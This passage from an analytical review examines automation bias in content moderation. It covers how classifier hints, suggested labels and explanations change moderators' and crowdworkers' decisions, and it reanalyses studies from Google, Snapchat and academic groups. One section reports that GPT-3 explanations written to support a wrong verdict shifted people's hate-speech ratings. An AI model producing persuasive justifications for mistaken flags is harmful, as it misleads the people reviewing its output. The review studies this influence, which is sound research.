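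Pre-filling accounts for only part of V2's gains. V2 also extended the hints from seven policies to 18, and from two to nine within violence, which the new layout made possible. Nobody tested line graphs and pre-filled segments on the same set of policies, so the effect of pre-filling alone is unknown.

Some of the figures may also be partly due to chance. The researchers attribute V1's improvement on live traffic to the videos with hints, yet precision rose by 9.82% on live traffic and by only 4.24% on hinted videos. If V1 had changed decisions only on hinted videos, the gain on live traffic could not have been the larger one. Perhaps moderators were reassured by a flat graph and made fewer wrong removals. A simpler explanation is that the live sample contained so few violations that a handful of decisions could change the result, but the paper gives no confidence intervals.

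V1 shortened reviews of violating videos by 14% for videos longer than ten minutes and by 20% for those longer than half an hour. Reviews with V2 took 3% longer than with V1, but moderators marked exact segments in 9% more of the violating videos and submitted 24% more segments per video.

### Whether a 35% acceptance rate rules out deference

Deodhar and colleagues report "little evidence" that moderators accept hints without checking them or miss violations that have no hint. On the first risk, they point out that moderators accepted 35% of the hints, close to the 40% precision the system was tuned for.

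This is the 1 − precision benchmark in another form. Even if moderators accepted as many hints as were correct, they may not have accepted the correct ones. The comparison does prove that they rejected or ignored some correct hints, at least one in eight if 40% of the hints were correct and they accepted only 35%.

The 40% precision figure is also uncertain. It was the minimum the researchers set when they chose the thresholds, and they do not report how many hints in the test were correct. Precision may have been higher, since moderators saw only the top-ranked segments. It may also have been lower, since only 13–20% of the hinted videos violated a policy. Even if every hint on a violating video was correct, 40% precision would require those videos to have averaged 2.7 to 4.5 times as many hints as the others. That is possible, because a violent video may contain many violent scenes. At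 a 35% acceptance rate, moderators would have wrongly accepted at least 100 of every 1,000 hints if precision was 25%, and passed over at least 250 correct ones if it was 60%.

The overall acceptance rate of 35% could also hide differences between moderators. For example, a quarter of them could have accepted 80% of their hints while the rest accepted 20%. The study has no breakdown by moderator.

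### Violations that had no hint

Deodhar and colleagues report that 56% of the segments moderators submitted with V2 did not overlap any hint, and they offer this as evidence that moderators did not develop blind spots. Moderators clearly did more than work through the machine's list, but they may still have searched less thoroughly than they would have without hints.

The study's other figures show why. Suppose moderators using V1 submitted 100 segments, all entered by hand. With V2 they would submit 124, of which 55 would overlap a hint and 69 would not. Those 69 are 31 fewer than the 100 they entered by hand with V1. The total would rise whether V2 filled in those 31 for them or they missed some of the 31 because they were dealing with hints instead of searching the whole video.

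Many of the unprompted segments may also concern policies for which V2 gave no hints, since it covered only 18 out of hundreds. An unmarked nudity violation is more worrying, whether the system has marked nudity elsewhere in the video or nowhere, because the moderator may assume the system has already checked for it. A participant in *VideoModerator* (2021), a small test of a tool for reviewing e-commerce videos, said that its timeline "already demonstrated the overall risk distribution". Separate counts for policies with and without hints would show whether Google's moderators made the same assumption.

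Moderators are much more likely to miss violations if they watch only the segments a model flags. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026) describes a system for short videos that would have moderators inspect only the interval the model picks out, instead of the full video, which averages 106 seconds. The researchers do not claim to have measured any saving in review time. In a sample of the system's errors, 34% were events it had missed, mostly QR codes that appeared for less than a second and gestures made while the host spoke off screen. A moderator who watched only the chosen interval would miss most of these too.

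### What the expert labels add

The comparison with experts is much better evidence than either the 35% or the 56%. If generalists had accepted hints indiscriminately, they would have marked many harmless videos as violations, and their precision should have fallen. Precision rose instead, and the rise in recall makes it unlikely that hints caused more missed violations than they prevented.

However, a net gain can include new mistakes. Suppose 150 of 1,000 hinted videos break a policy. Without V2's segments, generalists find 105 of them and mark 45 harmless videos as violations, so precision and recall are both 70%. With the segments, they find 120 and mark 40 harmless videos as violations, which raises precision to 75% and recall to 80%. These relative gains almost exactly match those in the table. The generalists might have made all 40 of these errors without the segments too, or V2 might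 have prevented 25 of the original 45 and caused 20 new ones. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have to report decisions on wrong hints alone and compare them with unaided decisions on the same videos.

Decisions about whole videos can also be right when the segment labels are wrong. If a moderator accepts a false hint for violence in a video that contains nudity, the video-level decision is right, but the false label remains and the creator may receive the wrong explanation. A moderator who finds one violation and misses three others is also right about the video. The expert results therefore give little assurance that the labels the researchers use to retrain the model are correct.

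Deodhar and colleagues argue that their quality measures are robust to automation bias because experts review videos comprehensively, "looking beyond ML-hints". This wording suggests that the experts saw the hints, though the paper does not make this clear. If they did, false hints accepted by both generalists and experts would count as correct decisions and lower the disagreement rate. That rate fell by nearly a third when V2 was introduced, which could reflect these shared errors or better decisions by the generalists.

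In the three months after V1's launch, moderators supplied 12–13% more positive labels in three policy areas, and the model's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises its performance across all thresholds, rose by 4.9–8.6%. The researchers measured the model's performance on labels that people had made without the pre-filled segments, but they do not report a similar check for the human results.

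### Highlights and findings from newer models

Google ran another test with working moderators two years later, this time using a language model and written content. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, used PaLM 2 to assess user-reported content and list the keywords behind each assessment, which the review tool highlighted in the text. Moderators who had opted in used the highlights for two weeks, and the researchers compared their decisions with those they had made in the previous two weeks, on more than 500 items in each period. Recall rose by 9 percentage points and precision by 11, with no significant change in review time.

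These are absolute gains, so they are easier to interpret than the 2022 figures, but the design is weaker. Volunteers may be unusually keen on the tool, and anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result. About 90% of the reports in this queue concerned harmless content, so 500 typical items would include only about 50 violations. That is too few for a nine-point rise in recall to reach the significance level that Thomas and colleagues report, so the sample probably had more than 500 items or a higher share of violations than the queue.

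The researchers warn that highlights could bias moderators towards agreeing with the model, but they do not report what happened when the highlights were wrong. There may have been many wrong highlights, because the researchers simplified the policies for the live queue so that the model would miss fewer violations. For example, a rule against dehumanising people because of their race might become a rule against any mention of a person's race.

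*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) compares reviews of the same items with and without an AI model's findings shown. The researchers' company generates video advertisements from shop listings. The reviewers were five internal staff rather than platform moderators, and they checked, among other things, whether each scene showed the product correctly. The model listed suspected faults, and reviewers had to accept or reject each one before submitting a review.

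On 60 advertisements, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the findings. Two people who reviewed the same advertisements without the findings marked 26% on average. One of the two reviewed them both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without. Fatigue explains some of the gap, because this person spent less time on each unaided review and found fewer faults as the session went on. Even so, unaided reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, the median time with the findings, had only 35% of scenes marked, compared with 65% for the majority who saw the findings on the same advertisements.

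The reviewers accepted 75% of the product findings. In a separate test on other advertisements, which people had labelled without seeing the model's output, only 46% of its flags were right. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that this does not prove over-trust, because the first set of advertisements probably had more faults, which would raise the model's precision. Their data are consistent with reviewers accepting either too many findings or too few. The model flagged 70% of scenes in the first set. If the unaided reviewers were right that about 26% of scenes were faulty, then at most 37% of the flagged scenes were faulty, and reviewers accepted far too many findings. If the model instead performed as it did in the separate test, where it flagged 26 of 29 faulty scenes and 30 of 91 sound ones, then about 65% of all scenes and 84% of the flagged ones were faulty, and reviewers rejected too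 many findings. Only blind labels on the same scenes could show which is true, and Google's comparison of 35% with 40% needs the same check.

These numbers may not carry over to content moderation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

*Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (2024) describes a closer equivalent that Google's advertising-safety team planned. The team would show reviewers a language model's summary of an advertiser as a hint and measure the effect on their performance, but it had no results yet.

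Other recent work tests whether language models can replace the reviewer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared models with a single review by a trained professional and scored both against labels that experts had settled. A majority vote of three models came within 1.8 points of the professional's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in one policy area and within 0.6 in another. Like the 2022 Google study, the paper reports only differences from the human baseline, so the professional's error rate remains unknown.

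Meta likewise compares its newer systems with its most experienced reviewers before letting the systems make enforcement decisions. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta trains these systems on past decisions by human reviewers. The systems may therefore repeat any false flags that reviewers accepted.

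## Suggested labels and anchoring in controlled experiments

Google's tests with working moderators showed that decisions improved overall when a tool suggested violations, but not how often a wrong suggestion caused a moderator to make a mistake. Experimenters can estimate this more closely because they choose at random who sees a suggestion and can plant wrong ones. But their experiments are less realistic, since most participants are crowdworkers or ordinary platform users and most of the tasks only resemble moderation.

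### How a label can change a judgment

A user writes "Someone should burn the council offices down" under a news story about parking fees. A moderator opens the comment and finds "incitement to violence" already entered in the form. The label could change the moderator's decision in at least four ways, and an experimenter would test for each one differently.

A moderator may start from the suggested label and not adjust far enough away from it. This is anchoring in the narrow sense, and it should appear even if the moderator knows the label carries no information, for example because an experimenter drew it at random.

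A label can also direct the search for evidence. A moderator who sees the label "incitement" may check whether the user has threatened anyone before, but never scroll up to the comment that shows the user is quoting a film. To detect this effect, an experimenter has to record what people open and read as well as what they decide. If it occurs, people who saw the label should look at different material and miss other violations that unaided people find.

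In doubtful cases the label may simply settle the matter, which can be reasonable. Take the classifier from the earlier example, which flags 90% of violations and 4% of harmless posts. It is 22.5 times as likely to flag a violation as a harmless post. If a moderator has read the comment and thinks there is a 50% chance that it breaks the rule, a flag should raise that to about 96%, provided the classifier's errors are unrelated to the moderator's. A moderator who starts at 1% should rise only to about 19%. A label that works this way changes many decisions on items that divide unaided people and few on items they agree about. (Classifiers and people often stumble over the same angry wording, though, and then the flag adds much less.)

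Finally, people may accept wrong labels because rejecting them takes more work. Accepting may take one click, while rejecting requires choosing another answer from a long list and typing a reason. Experimenters can test this by keeping the labels the same and making rejecting as quick as accepting. If people then accept fewer wrong labels, the extra work was part of the cause.

A count of accepted labels fits all four explanations, so the design of an experiment determines which of them it can tell apart.

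### Labels with no single right answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a language model's suggestions change the labels people choose on a subjective task. Their 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. For each excerpt, workers ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "getting back to normal". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme normally counted if at least three chose it. As with judging hate speech, reasonable people disagree about what a passage expresses, though the task is not moderation.

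One group worked unaided, a second saw a list headed "Suggested tags", a third saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested themes highlighted among the answers. The suggestions came from a late-2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers also repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model.

| Workers who had to choose the label | Share of GPT-4's labels chosen, unaided | Share chosen with suggestions |
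|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Majority voting can magnify a change in what individuals do. The average number of workers who choose a label is the sum of the shares of labels chosen by at least one, two, three, four and five workers. The table omits the shares for one and two, but each must lie between the share for three and 100%. The average unaided worker therefore chose between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels, and the average worker with suggestions chose between 65% and 78%. So the suggestions raised the individual rate by at least 11 percentage points, and possibly by much more.

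The measured accuracy of the suggestions depended on whether the workers used as the reference had seen them. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the majority label of unaided workers, but 0.79 against that of workers who had seen its suggestions as a list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. A developer who asked people to review a model's labels, then graded the model against the reviewed labels, would get a much higher score than if people had labeled unaided.

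The suggestions also changed how common a behavior appeared to be in the conversations. Unaided workers found "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while workers who saw the list found it in 19. A platform that uses reviewed flags to estimate how common a violation is could see a similar rise even if what users post did not change.

These results don't prove that the workers' labels got worse. GPT-4 may have misread the themes, or the unaided workers, whose agreement with one another was low to medium, may have overlooked some. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that hid a model's answers until annotators had made a first judgment, found that the model caught some obvious examples that people had missed in batches of more than 10,000. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the unaided crowd rather than experts, so their experiment is good evidence that the suggestions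 influenced workers but weak evidence that they made the labels less accurate.

At the three-of-five threshold, uptake of GPT-4's labels varied by only six points across the displays, so naming AI as the source cannot have made much difference. This makes it less likely that workers adopted the labels mainly because they place special trust in machines, though those who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed where the tags came from. All five workers chose a suggested label 38% of the time when it was highlighted among the answers, more often than with any other display. Highlighting both draws attention to an answer and saves workers the effort of searching for it, so this result does not show which effect increased uptake.

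Workers took longer with suggestions, averaging 54 seconds per excerpt unaided, 66 with highlights and about 78 with either list. The aided workers also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task than the unaided group, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often. Because confidence rose along with agreement with the model, a manager could not take a moderator's confidence as a sign of independent judgment.

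Agreement among reviewers would mislead the manager too. A platform that treats consensus as a sign of quality would have recorded the jump from 8% to 38% as an improvement. The jump is a group effect, and Yu and colleagues found that research on AI-assisted moderation focuses on individuals and neglects groups.

### Planted errors and the work of correcting them

Schroeder and colleagues had no settled answers, so they could not count the wrong suggestions that people accepted. Beck and colleagues could, because their emissions task, described earlier, had settled answers, and four of the seven readings that counted were wrong. The researchers also varied three features of the task independently:

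- Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a reading. The others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three readings were all right for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest.
- Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Workers who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer readings, so they accepted more wrong ones and changed fewer right ones. Since everyone saw the same seven readings, this is fairly direct evidence that people accept suggestions partly to save effort.

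But it did not make them less accurate. They handled 68% of the readings correctly, against 66% for workers who only had to mark errors, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment for the workers' characteristics. They accepted more wrong readings but made up for it by leaving more correct ones alone. With a less accurate tool, their overall accuracy could have been lower than that of the other workers.

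Three wrong readings at the start did not meaningfully change later decisions, although Beck and colleagues had expected the first impression to last. They suggest that people may arrive with firm beliefs about AI or may judge each table separately. Many workers may also have missed the early errors and so had no reason to become more careful. The bonus had no consistent effect either, perhaps because few workers thought they could win it or because workers were already doing their best.

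The time workers spent also did not distinguish mistakes from correct answers. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong readings and 55 on right ones, and 55 seconds on a table whether or not they answered correctly.

People do not always follow a machine label when they are unsure. For one table, 79% of workers overruled the AI's reading, which was correct. To see why it was correct, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

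### Attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people on how favourably they viewed AI and automation, and 1,230 of them checked the tables a week or more later. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic traits did. People who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong readings and were less accurate overall, while sceptics caught more errors but also changed more correct readings. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

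The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may reflect another trait, such as a habit of checking things. Much of the sceptics' higher accuracy may also be due to the test, in which more than half of the suggested readings were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong suggestions and accepts 85% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 55% and accepts 92%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 76% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. If 95% of suggestions are right, the sceptic scores 84% and the enthusiast 90%. A platform that hired sceptics to review a very precise classifier might get more wrong decisions, though it would still catch more of the classifier's errors.

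More than half of the workers had not taken the survey, and they performed much like those with favourable attitudes. Beck and colleagues consider these workers typical of the people an ordinary labelling project in the United States would recruit. They also point out that AI researchers probably view AI more favourably than most people, so researchers may miss errors when they check automated systems.

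### Human advice presented as AI output

In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a task much closer to moderation. Their 50 participants judged disputes between consumers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform similar to Yelp. In one dispute, a customer complained that a new bakery limited how many people could enter and made them pay separately, and the bakery replied that its opening had drawn an unexpected crowd. Participants said which side they supported on a five-point scale. Half judged 70 disputes unaided, and the other half judged 70 with advice they believed came from an AI system.

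The advice actually came from Dianping users, who can vote on such disputes. The researchers combined the voters' verdict with the best reasons voters gave, without using a model. This kept the quality of the advice steady, so a difference between the groups could not come from one model's made-up facts or another's authoritative tone. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice itself from the effect of believing that AI had produced it, because no third group saw the same advice attributed to a human. It also cannot show how people handle a model's real errors, because the participants never saw any.

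Li and colleagues measured bias rather than accuracy. They edited each dispute to add a cue that should not affect its merits, such as a threat, an offer of compensation or a link to an empty page. Each participant saw only one version of a dispute. The researchers compared verdicts on the edited and original versions. Several cues moved support towards the merchant, usually the more powerful party. A threat did so even when the consumer had made it. The table gives the average shift towards the merchant, calculated by multiplying each reported effect size by its standard deviation.

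| Cue added to the dispute | Unaided | With "AI" advice | Change by significance tests within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | 0.52 | 0.22 | Shrank |
| Offer of compensation | 0.50 | 0.36 | Shrank |
| Extra length | 0.35 | 0.25 | Shrank |
| Technical language | 0.27 | 0.13 (not significant) | Vanished |
| Appeal to a rule | 0.28 | 0.46 | Grew |
| Link to a source | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.30 | Appeared |

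Four other cues, including an emotional tone and a claim that everyone agrees, had no significant effect in either group.

The last column is less reliable than it looks, because a cue can reach statistical significance in one group and just miss it in the other even when the groups barely differ. For example, the link to a source counts as a new bias, but the shift it caused was almost the same with and without advice. It became significant mainly because the advised group's responses varied less. When Li and colleagues compared the two groups' verdicts on the same edited disputes, only the threat produced a significant difference (*p* = 0.014). If the advice had no effect and the tests of the ten cues were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one result that strong. The experiment provides some evidence that advice made people less impressed by threats, but little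 evidence that it strengthened any bias.

The interviews suggest how advice could do both. One participant said that the listed points of conflict helped them compare the logic of the two sides instead of being swayed by professional terms. Another trusted links more "given the verification by AI", but nobody had verified anything. The researchers had prepared the advice from the original dispute and inserted the empty link themselves.

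The averages also don't measure how often participants deferred. Half of the verdicts in the advice favoured merchants and half favoured consumers, so if people had followed all of them, their shifts in each direction would have largely cancelled out. The spread of the results is an indirect sign of influence. For all ten cues, the differences between verdicts on the edited and original versions of a dispute varied less in the advised group, which would happen if the same advice drew both versions towards the same verdict.

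### Deliberately wrong legal labels

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) deliberately included wrong labels. They also had an unaided group, which Beck and colleagues lacked. Their 450 participants acted as users who report illegal posts, not as moderators who rule on the reports. Each saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law, and had to choose which legal provision an illegal post broke and explain why.

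One group had no help. In another, the form highlighted a single provision and gave a short rationale. A third group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. In both assisted groups, the AI's output was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other. The wrong output might point to a closely related provision, an overly broad one or an unrelated one.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw a single highlighted provision chose the correct one less often than people who saw arguments about several. Their wrong choices were also further from the correct provision, especially when the AI's error was a near miss or too broad. A correct suggestion let them decide faster. Their written reasons were no better than those of unaided people and could be worse. The form asked them to justify their choice, but this may not have made them re-examine the post, because a person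 who has settled on a wrong provision may only look for reasons that fit it.

The highlighted provision always came with a rationale, so the label may not account for the whole effect. Experiments with misleading GPT-3 explanations have the same complication.

### From crowdworkers to working moderators

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be particularly easy to influence, and that people with specialist knowledge or ties to a community might reject more suggestions. None of these four experiments tested professional moderators. This matters less for the study by Li and colleagues, because Dianping leaves disputes to ordinary users and the study recruited people who used that kind of service.

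There are good reasons to expect more deference from professionals. Participants in these studies made between 10 and 70 judgments, while a moderator may do the same work all day for months. Beck and colleagues suspect that their task was too short for fatigue to show, and that the effort of entering corrections would matter more over a longer session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias, and a moderator with a productivity target has a reason to take such shortcuts.

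The volume of content makes that pressure hard to remove. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated human review of tweets that a classifier had ranked. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many, and the staffing that platforms report was too small to achieve high moderation rates. Many false alarms were also easy to mistake for violations. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. A hurried moderator who sees such a tweet already labeled "hate speech" may well leave the label unchanged.

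Moderators, however, know the rules. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok trains its annotators on guidelines that often run to tens of thousands of words. The rules on borderline sexual content alone have 17 subcategories. This training, which is far more than crowdworkers get, should help with the errors that Beck's participants found hardest, which depended on understanding rules shown on every screen. But training does not guarantee good labels, since Chen and colleagues also list low accuracy and consistency among the drawbacks of human annotation at TikTok.

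Moderators also learn which errors a particular classifier makes. Someone who has rejected the same false flag on breast-cancer photographs fifty times will check the next one more carefully, and this specific experience may matter more than the general attitude to AI that Beck and colleagues measured. But people learn only from errors they notice, and a moderator who wrongly accepts a flag may never find out unless the user appeals and someone passes the result back. At 95% precision, about 10 of every 200 flags are wrong, so a moderator who reviews them will mostly learn to trust the classifier. At 40% precision, 120 are wrong, and almost anyone would notice. Familiarity should therefore help moderators catch a poor classifier's errors more than the rare mistakes of a good one.

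Chen and colleagues report that model-generated labels cut human labelling work at TikTok by 27% to 85%, depending on the type of content. If models handle the clear cases, the cases left for people will be less clear on average, and those are the cases where a suggested label can most change a person's answer.

Suggested labels can also influence trained reviewers, as the test on video advertisements showed, though Google's moderators made better decisions with pre-filled segments. Labels will probably shift moderators' decisions too, but the crowdworkers' figures may not apply to them. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give moderators and crowdworkers the same posts with the same planted wrong labels, and have an unaided group of each review the posts without labels. Without the unaided groups, researchers could mistake moderators' better knowledge of the rules for resistance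 to the labels.

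## Explanations attached to a flag

An explanation adds a reason to the classifier's suggested label. An obviously bad reason can help a moderator spot a false flag, as when the system highlights a phrase that turns out to be harmless, but a plausible reason can make a false flag more convincing than the label alone would. Some experiments have found no measurable harm from explanations, while others have found them substantially persuasive, depending on the kind of explanation and who reads it.

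### Three ways to explain a flag

Suppose a classifier flags a post that reads "Old people are slugs."

A generic explanation gives the rule that the post supposedly breaks, such as "Content that compares people to animals because of a protected characteristic." Every post flagged under that rule gets the same text. Generic explanations are easy to produce because the system only has to sort posts into categories.

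A structured explanation tags passages in the post. For example, it would tag "Old people" as the target and "are slugs" as a dehumanising comparison. The moderator can check each tag against the words it covers.

A language model can instead write an explanation in free text: "The post likens older people to slow, unpleasant creatures, which implies that they deserve less respect." Such an explanation can spell out an insult that the post only hints at. The explanation is also harder to check, because the moderator can't point to where an implication starts and ends.

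### The test with Snapchat's moderators

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) compared generic and structured explanations with 25 working Snapchat moderators, all of whom had experience with abusive language and none of whom was a new hire. Each moderator judged 800 English posts with no explanation, 800 with a generic one and 800 with a structured one. The researchers varied the order of the three settings and rotated the blocks of posts between them, so a difference between settings was unlikely to come from one block being easier.

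The posts and their correct explanations came from a public research dataset. Calabrese and colleagues did not use a model to generate the tags, because the best one available had an F1 score of only 53% and its mistakes would have hidden the effect of good explanations. They simulated a much better model and planted errors by hand. Each block of 800 had this make-up:

| Posts | Content | Explanation | Verdict if the moderator accepts the flag unread |
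|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Hateful | Correct | Right |
| 80 | Hateful | Wrong | Right |
| 80 | Harmless | Presents the post as a violation | Wrong |

Structured explanations saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post. Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post, so this saved 7.4% of their time, or about 18 minutes over a four-hour block. The estimated effect of generic explanations was 0.02 seconds, well within the margin of error.

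With structured explanations, nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. The three slower moderators had all started with structured explanations, so they may have been slow because the posts were unfamiliar.

In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they looked at generic explanations only when in doubt, and another 12% said they ignored them. This may help explain why the generic text made no difference, since people who know the rulebook gain little from reading a rule again. By contrast, 60% said they used the structured explanations consistently, and 84% preferred them. Moderators also complained about inaccurate explanations, so they had noticed at least some of the planted errors.

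### What the unchanged accuracy shows

Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. But overall accuracy barely measures deference here, because 90% of the posts were hateful and a moderator who called every post a violation would have scored 90%. Without explanations, the most accurate moderator scored 92% and the least accurate 73%.

The wrongly explained hateful posts don't test acceptance of a false flag either, because the flags on them are correct. If the post is "My neighbour Tom is right, old people are slugs" and the tags name Tom as the target, a moderator who accepts the flag without reading still makes the right decision. These posts can test whether moderators notice the bad explanation and reject a correct flag because of it. Accuracy on them did not change significantly.

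Only the harmless posts show whether moderators accept false flags. In a post such as "Old people are slugs? Shut up, my gran runs marathons," correct tags would mark "Shut up" as disagreement with the insult. The researchers deleted tags like that one, or added false ones, so that a harmless post appeared to break the rule. Accuracy on these posts did not change significantly. The same people also judged harmless posts with no explanation, so the study has an unaided comparison for wrong hints, which Google's test of pre-filled segments lacked.

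The study is still a weak test of small effects. Each moderator judged 80 harmless posts per setting. If a moderator got 70% of them right unaided, that score would have to fall by about 15 points for the change to be clearly more than chance. Pooling all 25 moderators gives 2,000 judgments per setting, which would be enough to detect a fall of about 3 points if the judgments were independent. The smallest detectable fall was larger than that because the moderators shared the same 240 harmless posts. Calabrese and colleagues report that the differences were not significant but give no margin of error.

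The planted errors may also have been easier to reject than real ones. The researchers edited them to avoid obvious blunders, but started from a sample of harmless posts. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on posts whose wording also confuses people. The researchers also told moderators to judge the post and not whether the explanation was correct, a reminder that moderators with productivity targets don't get on every shift.

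Another weakness is that the researchers scored professionals against crowdsourced labels, although platforms treat their moderators' decisions as the standard. The researchers relabelled some posts to fit platform policy and used the same labels in every setting, so labelling errors should not favour one setting over another. But if moderators would have judged some "harmless" posts to be violations anyway, a false explanation could not have misled them on those posts, which would shrink any measured effect.

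The experiment makes it unlikely that structured explanations cause experienced moderators to accept false flags in large numbers. It does not rule out several extra mistakes per hundred false flags, which would matter on a large platform.

### GPT-3's case for either verdict

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, found that free-text explanations had much more influence. They recruited 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States to rate 100 tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The tweets' original labellers had disagreed on half of them. Each participant rated one tweet, and three people rated each tweet under each of eight conditions, including a baseline without explanations.

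The researchers asked GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to explain why a tweet was hateful and, separately, why the same tweet was not. One of the two explanations therefore supported the wrong verdict.

In one tweet, a user suggested banning Nazis before worrying about the user's own tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4. Three who read a GPT-3 explanation against the tweet, which was that it played down Nazi ideology, rated it 4, 1 and 4. Those who read the opposite explanation rated it 2, 1 and 1.

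The averages for all 100 tweets show how much the wording of the prompt mattered. The plain prompt was only a request for GPT-3 to explain the verdict it was given, and the other version added "Let's think step-by-step."

| Explanation shown | Average rating, harmless tweets | Average rating, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Plain, "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Plain, "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
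| Plain, both | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, "not hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both | 3.13 | 4.11 |

Plain explanations for the wrong verdict raised the ratings of harmless tweets by 0.48 and lowered those of hateful tweets by 0.39. Step-by-step explanations for the wrong verdict changed the ratings by only 0.09 and 0.15, and neither change was significant. Step-by-step explanations for the right verdict still had a clear effect, of 0.47 on harmless tweets and 0.43 on hateful ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning in steps made GPT-3 produce convoluted arguments for wrong verdicts, and that readers noticed.

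GPT-3 argued more persuasively that tweets were hateful than that they were harmless. Readers rated its plain case against harmless tweets 3.37 out of 5 for persuasiveness, not far below the 3.60 for its case against hateful ones. Its defence of hateful tweets scored only 2.33. Many of the harmless tweets contained slurs or swearing, which the model could cite as evidence. Classifiers often wrongly flag posts like these, so a model may easily produce a persuasive justification for a mistaken flag.

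Wang and colleagues' best-known result is that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, but chance could account for some of that figure. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three people who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three other people who saw none. If four in five people would call a tweet hateful, a panel of three reaches that verdict about 90% of the time, so two panels that saw no explanation would disagree on about 19% of such tweets. The researchers had no second panel without explanations, so they could not measure how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

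The 20% therefore does not measure how often explanations caused mistakes. The average ratings are better evidence of persuasion, because they rose or fell depending on which side GPT-3's explanation supported.

### Why the two experiments differ

Snapchat's moderators knew their platform's rules, while Wang's participants had a short definition of hatefulness and a single tweet to judge. Expertise probably explains part of the difference, but crowdworkers don't defer more just because a system shows its reasons. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked 480 crowdworkers to estimate what share of people would find a Wikipedia comment toxic. Some were shown a classifier's estimate, which was wrong for most of the comments because the researchers had deliberately chosen many that it misjudged. Seeing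 it raised agreement with the classifier from 43% to about 53%. Highlighting the words behind the estimate left agreement at 53% and did not improve accuracy.

People took 10 seconds per comment when they saw highlights with the estimate, compared with 11.9 seconds when they saw the estimate alone. So untrained people, much like Snapchat's moderators, became faster without getting better at catching the classifier's errors. The estimate swayed them, as suggested labels do in other experiments, but adding highlights did not sway them further.

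When people saw highlights without an estimate, their false negative rate rose from 27.6% to 35.3% and their false positive rate fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues think that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic passages elsewhere. In the closest test at Snapchat, moderators did not miss significantly more hateful posts when the explanation was wrong because one relevant passage had lost its tag.

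Unlike a tag, a written explanation can argue for a judgment. Wang's two prompts show that the argument itself matters, because their false explanations had different effects on similar crowdworkers reading about the same tweets. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) also found in *BiasX* that free text could mislead. Their 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts, some with explanations by GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model. The model wrote that one subtly toxic post was harmless. Only 39.8% of the people who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

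Free-text explanations written by experts raised accuracy in the same experiment by 4.7 percentage points overall, and by more than 7 points on the hard posts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the explanations made people think more carefully. That may be true, but every expert explanation was correct, so people could also have improved by believing what they read. With these explanations, the median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15.

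The choice of posts probably widened the gap between Wang's results and Snapchat's. Without any explanation, Wang's participants rated the harmless tweets 3.16 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale. They were already unsure, which made them easier to sway.

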